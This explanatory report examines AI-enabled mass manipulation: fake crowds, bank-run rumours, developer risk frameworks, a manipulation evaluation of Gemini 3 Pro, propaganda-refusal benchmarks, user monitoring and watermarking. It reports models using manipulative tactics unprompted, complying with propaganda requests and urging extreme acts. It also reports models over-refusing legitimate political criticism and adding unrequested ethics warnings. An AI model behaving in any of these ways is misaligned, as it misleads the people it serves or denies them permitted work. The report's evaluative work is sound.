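A fake crowd can instigate harmful acts by changing what people think others are doing, even if it doesn't change what anyone wants. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why that can matter. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

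In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody will go second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but a newspaper would report a mass riot in one case and a lone vandal in the other.

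Suppose that a fake video convinces everyone in the second crowd that two people have joined. The result is:

1. The person with threshold 0 riots, as before.
2. The two people with threshold 2 join because they believe that two others are already rioting.
3. There are now three real rioters, so the person with threshold 3 joins, then the person with threshold 4, until all 100 are rioting.

The deception only has to last until three people have joined. After that, a fact-check of the video would come too late, because the remaining people are responding to a real crowd.

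Most false reports would not have this effect. In another invented crowd of 100, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, and people go home if the crowd is too small for them. Without a false report, the riot settles at about four people. If everyone believes that seven have joined, slightly fewer than seven do, and the riot shrinks back to about four. If everyone believes that ten have joined, slightly more than ten do, and the riot grows until it includes everyone. An exaggeration therefore has a lasting effect only if it pushes the crowd past a tipping point, which nobody can locate in advance.

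Expecting a large turnout makes some people more likely to join a protest and others less likely. The economist Felipe González found some support for thresholds in Chile's 2011 student protests, where students were more likely to skip school once they could expect over 40% of their social network to do the same. In Hong Kong, however, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told randomly chosen students how many of their peers planned to join a march in 2016. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt they weren't needed. A fake crowd could therefore reduce turnout as well as increase it.

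### Invented protests in Europe

Fake crowds became common on social media in autumn 2026. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes many AI-generated protest videos on TikTok, which experts believed were meant to polarise society. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) examined a clip captioned "Do you stand with this massive crowd?" The fact-checkers found an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools and noticed protesters appearing from nowhere.

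Another clip, of a march with British and English flags, had thousands of shares by late November, according to Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026). A voice in it says that the mainstream media refuse to show the march, and another line draws attention to the size of the crowd. The easiest way to check whether a huge march happened is to see whether any news organisation covered it, but a viewer who accepts the remark about the media will take the absence of coverage as further proof.

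No published evidence shows that these videos increased turnout at any real protest, and sharing a video takes far less commitment than marching. The threshold model suggests that a clip of a past or undated march should have little immediate effect on turnout, since it gives viewers nothing to join. It might still make them expect a bigger crowd next time, or mislead them about how many people share their views, which is also the main danger researchers see in AI swarms.

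A fake video of a crowd gathering now at a named place nearby would be a better test of the theory and a greater danger. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing turnout in towns where a fake clip spread widely with turnout in similar towns where it did not. They would have to allow for the likelihood that such clips spread most where people were already planning to protest.

### Market panics and bank runs

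Financial panics fit the model better than protests do, because people can act on a false report within seconds and without leaving home. On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account that posted it had a verification badge and appeared to belong to the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials said there had been no explosion.

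One false sentence had a larger effect ten years earlier. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the same index fell by almost 1% before recovering. The comparison is rough, since markets differ from day to day, but it suggests that a trusted account matters more than a convincing picture.

Markets recover when traders learn the truth, but a false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a solvent one may fail if enough customers demand their money at once. People who know the rumour is false still have a reason to withdraw if they expect others to believe it, whereas someone who knows that a protest is invented has no reason to turn up.

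Online communication can speed up real bank runs. On 9 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank announced heavy losses, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The finance researcher Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that, during the panic, banks with more exposure to Twitter suffered larger stock market losses, even after allowing for their financial weaknesses. But Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, so its collapse doesn't show what a fabricated rumour could do to a healthy bank.

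The most direct evidence on AI rumours comes from a British study published in February 2025 by Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They showed 500 bank customers AI-generated content suggesting that their money was not safe. A third said they were extremely likely to move it, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The study estimated that £10 spent on advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

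That estimate is hard to believe. If an advertisement cost £5 per thousand views, £10 would buy 2,000 views, and customers would have to move an average of £500 out of the bank per view. Participants also only had to say what they might do, and Chen and colleagues found that far fewer people respond to a real advertisement than to a paid survey. Both organisations behind the bank study work on countering disinformation, which gives them an interest in a striking result.

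Deposit insurance provides some protection because customers who are sure of getting their money back have little reason to join a run. In the model, insurance raises their thresholds. It gave Silicon Valley Bank little protection because about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. A false rumour is therefore most dangerous to a bank with large uninsured deposits and some real weakness, where a few big customers can start a run before the bank can respond.

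## Should mass manipulation count as a severe risk, and can it be tested for?

Before releasing a new model, leading AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. They disagree about whether mass manipulation should also count as a severe risk. An EU code of practice includes it, Google has a provisional threshold for it, and OpenAI prefers to look for misuse after release. Tests on 10,101 people show that researchers can measure how well a model persuades someone in a conversation, but nobody has shown that a high score predicts harm to a population.

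### How severe-risk frameworks work

A severe-risk framework is a developer's plan for dangers on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. For each danger, it sets a threshold, describes how the developer will test whether a model has reached it, and specifies safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes Anthropic's first framework. Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched them with safeguards, and promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Regulators in California, New York and the EU later built on such frameworks.

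Hacking suits this approach well. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, sets the threshold at a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A developer would have to secure such a model against theft before building it, and check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities.

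Manipulation is harder to measure than hacking ability. A hacking challenge has a definite solution, whereas a persuasive model changes some people's minds by some amount, depending on the topic. Persuasion also has good uses. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes persuasion that uses facts to help people choose in their own interest from *harmful manipulation*, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories and one that talks people into them would both do well on a simple test of persuasiveness.

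### Where the EU and the developers stand

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is defined as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It may involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

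For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. METR points out that the code leaves the wording of these levels to the developer. Defining them is difficult for manipulation. One conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 has already moved opinion on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations in a survey, so a developer would have to describe a higher level and explain how to recognise it.

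Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it. Those changes must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold contains no numbers, and Google warns that it may change substantially.

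For a model that reached this threshold, Google recommends security level 2+, which protects the model against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Security matters because anyone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. Google argues that the risk does not justify stricter measures that would seriously hold back innovation, because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

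Google recommends the same security level for models that could greatly assist a biological or cyber attack, so it does not rank manipulation below those dangers in this respect. It reserves higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. But its first reason is weaker than it looks, because slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it, and gradual changes in opinion are among the hardest harms to notice. The second reason also needs evidence, since correcting the false name that spread after the Southport murders did not end the riots.

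OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as just reaching "medium" risk in that category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. The company now required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not explain which of these tests persuasion had failed. The last is an obvious candidate, because a campaign that changes opinions over several months is not instantaneous and may be reversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

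Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed it among four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. The document is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the company may have given regulators more detail.

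Anthropic treats manipulation as a matter for legal compliance more than as a priority of its own. The thresholds in its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but it did not mention manipulation among the risks covered when it introduced that framework in December 2025. The company's June 2026 proposal for regulation also omits manipulation from its priorities, which are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

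Other developers had done less by late 2025. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, lists frameworks for the five American companies but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's framework at the time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's also covered loss of control and limited how often its models could lie in an honesty test. Neither had a threshold for mass manipulation.

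The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China, and the consultancy Concordia AI had gone further in July 2025, publishing a framework that includes persuasion and manipulation among its risks. In the laboratory's own tests, most models fell into the "yellow" zone for this risk, where the framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, but none reached the "red" zone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, concludes that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing does in experiments. It finds that real-world use of such content for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread, though it may increase as models improve.

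Some of the disagreement among developers comes from different definitions. Google's threshold concerns people who talk with a model, while OpenAI's category concentrates on campaigns that use one. The EU's definition covers both. Dark Clark, the Russian operation that used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, reached the Peruvian and Polish press without any persuasive conversations between readers and a chatbot, so it would not count towards Google's threshold. A popular chatbot that quietly slanted its answers could come close to that threshold without any outside campaign for OpenAI's investigators to find.

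### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Some frameworks define severe harm with numerical thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. California's frontier AI law uses similar figures. These thresholds suit a chemical attack or a power grid failure, where investigators can count the victims and trace the harm to one event.

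Manipulation could also cause a disaster of this size. Incitement that set off a massacre would easily pass the first figure, and a false rumour that destroyed a large bank might pass the second. But the same number of deaths can fall outside the definition if they are spread out. Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot used by 10 million people gives slightly misleading health advice, which raises each user's risk of dying that year by one in 100,000:

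10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 extra deaths

That is twice the threshold, but the deaths would not form a single incident, and nobody would see them in the statistics. If 0.8% of such a group normally die each year, about 80,000 users would die anyway, and chance would typically move that total by nearly 300 in either direction. Even with perfect records, an investigator could not identify the 100 victims or tell from the total that there were any.

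Political harm fits this definition even less well, because it may involve neither deaths nor property. If false content changed half a million votes, it might change the government, yet the damage under this definition could still be zero. OpenAI's figures are only an example of severe harm, so the company can count a campaign to manipulate an election as severe even if it does not reach those figures. But the figures do not help anyone decide how large such a campaign would have to be.

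One solution is to drop the words "single incident" and count all the harm that one model causes in a year. That would cover the health example, at least in principle. But someone would have to separate the model's contribution from everything else that affects health, and a large number of ordinary mistakes could be classified as a catastrophe.

The EU code avoids the problem by setting no numerical harm threshold for systemic risks. It refers instead to risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It treats speed and irreversibility as contributing to a systemic risk but does not require either, whereas OpenAI's 2025 criteria excluded any risk that had neither. The EU's approach takes better account of slow harm but leaves much more room for argument. A developer and a regulator could look at the same evidence about elections and disagree about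 whether the effect on society was significant, and counting victims would not settle the disagreement.

There is a reasonable case for keeping manipulation on the list even though nobody has documented a severe case caused by AI. Severe-risk frameworks exist to prevent harms that have not yet happened, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. The case is weaker on the link between capability and harm. A working biological weapon would plainly endanger many people, but a model that can move opinion by ten points in a survey may have no audience, may persuade people of something true, or may have an effect that disappears within a few weeks.

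### How Google DeepMind tested for manipulation

Google DeepMind has published an unusually detailed attempt to measure a model's capability for harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro, covering three topics in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

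Each person began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy studies, they rated a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

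- **Cards:** they read a set of cards that favoured one option.
- **Hidden goal:** they talked with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one option but not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Told to manipulate:** they talked with the model, which had a secret goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by spending or investing some of their bonus payment. The researchers explained at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

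The study measured *efficacy*, which is how often people changed their beliefs or acted in the way the model encouraged, compared with people who read the cards. It also measured *propensity*, which is how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and blaming another group.

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. In finance, for example, 327 people switched to the fund that the model favoured after talking with the version told to manipulate, and 175 did not. Among people who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not:

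(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 3.44

A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. The table gives the results for the version told to manipulate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where an interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured side | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
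| Became much surer of the favoured side | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Gave, invested or spent money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model changed people's beliefs more than their actions. In the policy studies, nearly half of those who had disagreed with the model's side switched to it, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. But only 15% donated money, compared with 12% of those who read the cards.

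These ratios compare two kinds of persuasion, because the cards were one-sided too. They therefore probably understate how far a conversation can move someone who would otherwise have heard nothing, and they are hard to compare with results from studies whose control groups talked about something unrelated.

### Did manipulative tactics help?

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The model therefore used some of these tactics without instructions to manipulate.

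Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably change the outcome. In the policy studies, about 49% of opponents switched sides after talking with the version told to manipulate, compared with 46% for the other version, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra tactics had a clearer effect in three cases. They made people surer of their choice of fund and supplement, and they persuaded more people to switch supplements. In the other cases, a one-sided argument did about as well without them. That fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals.

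Some tactics may even have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random. A model may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

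The counts of tactics are also less certain than they look, because another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set. It agreed only weakly with experts on a small sample of the hard cases, although the experts agreed with it more than with ordinary people. Whether a warning about crime is an appeal to fear or a relevant fact is often a matter of judgement.

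A test of propensity alone would therefore be a poor guide to how many people a model can influence, but it has the big advantage of not needing human subjects. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models would try to persuade someone towards harmful beliefs or illegal acts, and found that they often would when simply asked. Researchers can ask a model to recruit for a terrorist group without exposing anyone to the result, whereas testing whether it could recruit real people would be indefensible. Google DeepMind tests models on such dangerous topics separately from these studies.

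### What one subject or country reveals about another

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's success at manipulation in one subject did not reliably predict its success in another. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. They recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it, which would make testing a general-purpose chatbot slow and expensive.

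In their raw figures, much of the difference appears to come from the cards. In health, 58% of the people whose first choice matched the cards became much surer of it, compared with 17% in finance. The health cards were reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Among people who talked with the version told to manipulate, the figures were 59% in health and 49% in finance. On this measure, the model strengthened more people's views in health, where it supposedly did worst. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong health cards may explain part of the gap. They also mention that participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

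Regulators would also need to know whether a model that is more persuasive on one topic is usually more persuasive on others. These studies could not show this because they tested only one model. If a model twice as persuasive as its predecessor about investments were usually about twice as persuasive about politics and health too, a cheap test on one topic could serve as a warning for all three. To find out, researchers would have to run the same studies on several models and check whether the models ranked in the same order in each study.

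The differences between countries need similar care. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, for instance, they were more likely to commit themselves to an action or spend money, even though their existing views strengthened less. But these comparisons combined people who had talked with the model and people who had read the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions whether or not they had talked with the model. The results are a good reason not to assume that American findings apply in India, but they do not establish that the AI was more or less manipulative there.

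The studies also leave out most of the dangers in OpenAI's definition. They cover private text conversations, not fake crowds, generated videos or articles for covert campaigns. Participants had no previous attachment to the invented funds and supplements, and they gave their final answers straight after the conversation. Not every change of mind was harmful, since the model sometimes argued for the safer fund, and someone who took that advice may have been better off. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

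When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold. That may well be right, because the threshold requires severe harm as well as persuasive ability. But readers cannot tell from the odds ratios what result would have led Google to conclude otherwise.

### Test before release, or monitor afterwards?

A good deal of evidence supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because harm depends heavily on how content is distributed. In the eight-week field experiment, the same assistant moved opinion roughly ten times as far in one open conversation as in weeks of hidden persuasion. A Russian operation requested six tweets from ChatGPT at the same time, and they drew between 57 and more than 150,000 views each. No test of the model could have predicted these differences, which came from how people used it and who its output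 reached.

A high score may also be of little help to the developer in deciding what to do. The developer should train the model to refuse requests for deceptive propaganda whatever the score. Making the model less persuasive in general might also make it worse at explaining vaccines or correcting rumours. Google could also decide not to act on a high score, because its framework lets it consider whether rival models have the same ability with weaker safeguards. If every leading model becomes highly persuasive, each developer can argue that its own release adds little to the danger.

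But monitoring works only while a developer can see what users are doing. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how they use it and can't recall it. The Chinese operators whose plan ChatGPT refused to help with went ahead anyway, and had tried open-weight models. OpenAI has released open-weight models too. For these models, testing before release is the developer's last chance to find a problem and decide not to publish.

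Testing can also catch faults in the developer's own product, which monitoring for misuse is likely to miss. Investigators looking for fake accounts will not discover that an update has made a chatbot slightly more eager to agree with angry users, or slightly one-sided about immigration. A developer can detect such changes before release by asking the old and new versions the same questions and comparing their answers, without having to predict who will read them.

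The EU code requires signatories to evaluate a model before they put it on the market and to keep gathering information about its effects afterwards. They must also give independent evaluators access to the model, normally including a version with few safeguards. Requiring both kinds of evidence is more sensible than choosing one, but it does not settle how much weight a developer should give to a test score when deciding whether to release a model.

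Supporters of testing would need to show that scores predict what happens in ordinary use. A developer could put several models through the DeepMind studies, then give each model to a random group of consenting users for a few months. The test would be a useful warning if the models that scored highest also changed their users' views the most. If scores were unrelated to how much users' views changed, the test would mainly measure how people behave in paid studies. Supporters would also have to state in advance what score would lead the developer to delay a release or add a safeguard.

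Supporters of monitoring would need to show how much it misses. OpenAI has published the campaigns it caught, but a list of successes does not reveal how many others there were. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish, and their method could help here. Two teams would search for campaigns independently, and the overlap would give a rough total:

estimated total = found by first team × found by second team ÷ found by both

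In an invented example, a developer finds 20 campaigns that use its model and outside researchers find 15, of which 5 are on both lists. The developer found a third of the researchers' campaigns, so its 20 are estimated to be about a third of all campaigns, which gives a total of 60. The true total would probably be higher, because careless operators are easier for both teams to catch.

Monitoring would also have to detect slow changes in what users believe. When a developer introduces a new model, it could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old one for a few months and survey both groups about contested subjects. A standard rule gives the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.02 SD:

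people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ 0.02² = 40,000

That would be an enormous sample for an academic study, but it is a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users. The developer would need participants' consent, and people who agree to answer surveys may differ from those who do not. Outside researchers should choose the questions and publish the results, because a company that found its own product was changing people's politics would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

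## Which safeguards by developers and platforms work?

Developers and platforms can interrupt harmful generated content when a developer builds a model, when someone tries to use it, when the content spreads, and when an audience decides whether to believe it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) organises its proposals around these four points.

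Refusals work fairly well for developers who have put effort into them, but users can switch to another model. In a recent audit, platforms labelled 61% of the AI files that researchers uploaded as a test, and labels do not always affect viewers as intended. Corrections change beliefs but tend to arrive late. There is no good evidence that any of these measures has prevented a riot, though reports to the police may have stopped some individual attacks.

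### Training models to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of them and rewarding refusals. The model then has to recognise new requests of the same kind, which is hard with propaganda because a post promoting a government's false claim can look much like any other political post.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on such requests. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It picks out claims that would do serious harm if widely believed, and the scores exclude any that a fact-check rates as true. The researchers asked each model to write social media content supporting the claims, and a second model judged whether the reply repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. They also tested 50 harmless facts, such as Paris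 hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 accurate statements critical of China. The table shows how often some of the models complied.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Accurate criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
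| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Models can refuse to write propaganda, but some of the low scores come from caution about politics in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless facts. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted harmless facts much more readily than accurate criticism of China, which suggests that they filter by political sensitivity as well as by harm.

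The compliance rate also does not capture differences in what the models wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but it removed most of the harmful content in 35% of its replies and never made a claim worse. The three Ministral models added invented details or otherwise escalated the claim in more than 60% of replies. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages.

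Refusals can also block legitimate speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how models responded to requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, models refused 14% of requests for countries with permissive speech laws and 34% for countries with restrictive ones. These refusals may most affect people who already have few safe ways to criticise their rulers.

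Models can be much better at avoiding open calls for violence. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade someone to support acts such as mass murder. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 35% of cases. When the researchers let Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer, its rate fell from about 90% to about 25%.

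These companies have since released newer models, but the earlier swings still show that results can change sharply between versions. Claude Opus 5 also complied with more propaganda requests than its predecessor, which complied with about 3%. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests for every release and at every setting that users can choose.

Video generators also fail to refuse many hateful requests. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave four of them 50 antisemitic and hateful requests (ADL, 2025). OpenAI's Sora 2 refused the most, at 60%.

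### Monitoring users and alerting the police

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch how people use it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag worrying activity and trained staff who read it in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

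In the Tumbler Ridge case, a person reviewed the flagged account, so the process failed when deciding whether to tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's policy chief O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, which no longer require a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary said the company would refer the same account today. The company also promised to get better at finding people who open new accounts after a ban, as the attacker had done.

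OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those figures.

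Two cases show how hard it is to judge whether referring users to law enforcement prevents violence. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation, according to Rijo. Either referral may have saved a life, but nobody can know what the men would have done.

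Human review also takes time and staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. To count how often review fails, police could establish after each serious attack whether the attacker had used a chatbot, whether its developer had flagged the account, and how long any review had taken.

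OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and may pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending the chat stops any encouragement from the chatbot, but also any attempt to talk the person out of an attack. The man who broke into Windsor Castle gave himself up after remembering a chatbot's message. OpenAI should therefore test whether users calm down, open another account or move to a rival chatbot after it ends a chat.

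### What open-weight models put out of reach

None of this monitoring covers downloaded copies of open-weight models, and the developer cannot correct faults in those copies. The downloaded file includes the model's trained refusals, which users can remove, but not the filters on the developer's service. In the InfoOps Bench test, the developer's service for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about criticism of China. Someone running a downloaded copy would not encounter that filter.

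*Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Across all the models, 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% gave a warning followed by the help requested. Two models whose safety training had been removed, however, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Developers can release a model openly without neglecting safety, since the open-weight Falcon3 ranked among the safest models in the pilot, alongside Claude.

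Developers can test how well refusals survive tampering before they publish a model. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models can also monitor their customers, which matters because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models themselves. But these measures come too late for written propaganda, since small models that run on a laptop can already write it well enough. Restrictions on access may still help with realistic video, where the quality of the model makes more difference.

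### Marking files where they are made

If a developer can't prevent a fake, it can at least mark the file so that others can recognise it. The two main methods are attaching a record to the file and hiding a pattern in the content.

The best-known record is the Content Credential, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, the manifest, which is a signed set of statements about where a file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. In outline, it works like this:

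1. A camera or AI tool creates the file and calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if the content changes.
2. The tool writes the manifest, including the hash, and signs it with a secret digital key. A certificate identifies the signer.
3. If someone edits the file with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed entry.
4. A platform or viewer recalculates the hash and checks the signature. A mismatch shows that someone has altered the content since the last signature.

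The check is reliable as long as the manifest is there. But a screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and most platforms remove the manifest when they re-encode an upload to save space. Genuine photographs and fakes both lose their manifests this way, so a missing manifest doesn't show whether a picture is real. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that the credentials can confirm a file's origin without establishing that its content is accurate. For example, a real photograph of an old riot would pass the check even if its caption were false.

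Google's SynthID is a watermark, a signal placed in the pixels, sound or words themselves. For images, one neural network makes changes too small for people to see, and another looks for them later. The signal is spread across the picture, so it can survive compression and moderate cropping. This kind of mark helped Full Fact identify the fake Manchester protest.

SynthID hides a signal in text by slightly changing the model's choice of words. It uses a secret key to score the words that the model might use next, and makes the model more likely to choose those with higher scores. A detector with the key can then check whether high-scoring words appear more often than they would by chance.

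A simplified example explains why this works poorly on short posts. Suppose that the key favours half of all possible words at each step, so ordinary text contains 50% favoured words, and that watermarked text contains 60%:

25 words: 15 favoured instead of 12.5, a gap of 1 standard deviation

400 words: 240 favoured instead of 200, a gap of 4 standard deviations

The longer text is very unlikely to be ordinary writing, but a 25-word comment could easily have 15 favoured words by chance. Thorough rewriting or translation also weakens the signal.

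Both methods depend on the developer taking part, and someone running an open-weight model can usually leave the mark out. A watermark can also mislead people who treat it as proof that content is fake, because a genuine photograph brightened with an AI tool may carry the same mark as an invented scene.

### Do platforms show the labels?

Marks help most viewers only if platforms read them and display a label. *Indicator*, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this by posting AI content from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In its first audit, in October 2025, it found labels on 169 of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, from March 2026. That September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten tools for *Drowning in AI Slop*.

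| Platform | Labelled in March (Indicator) | Labelled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
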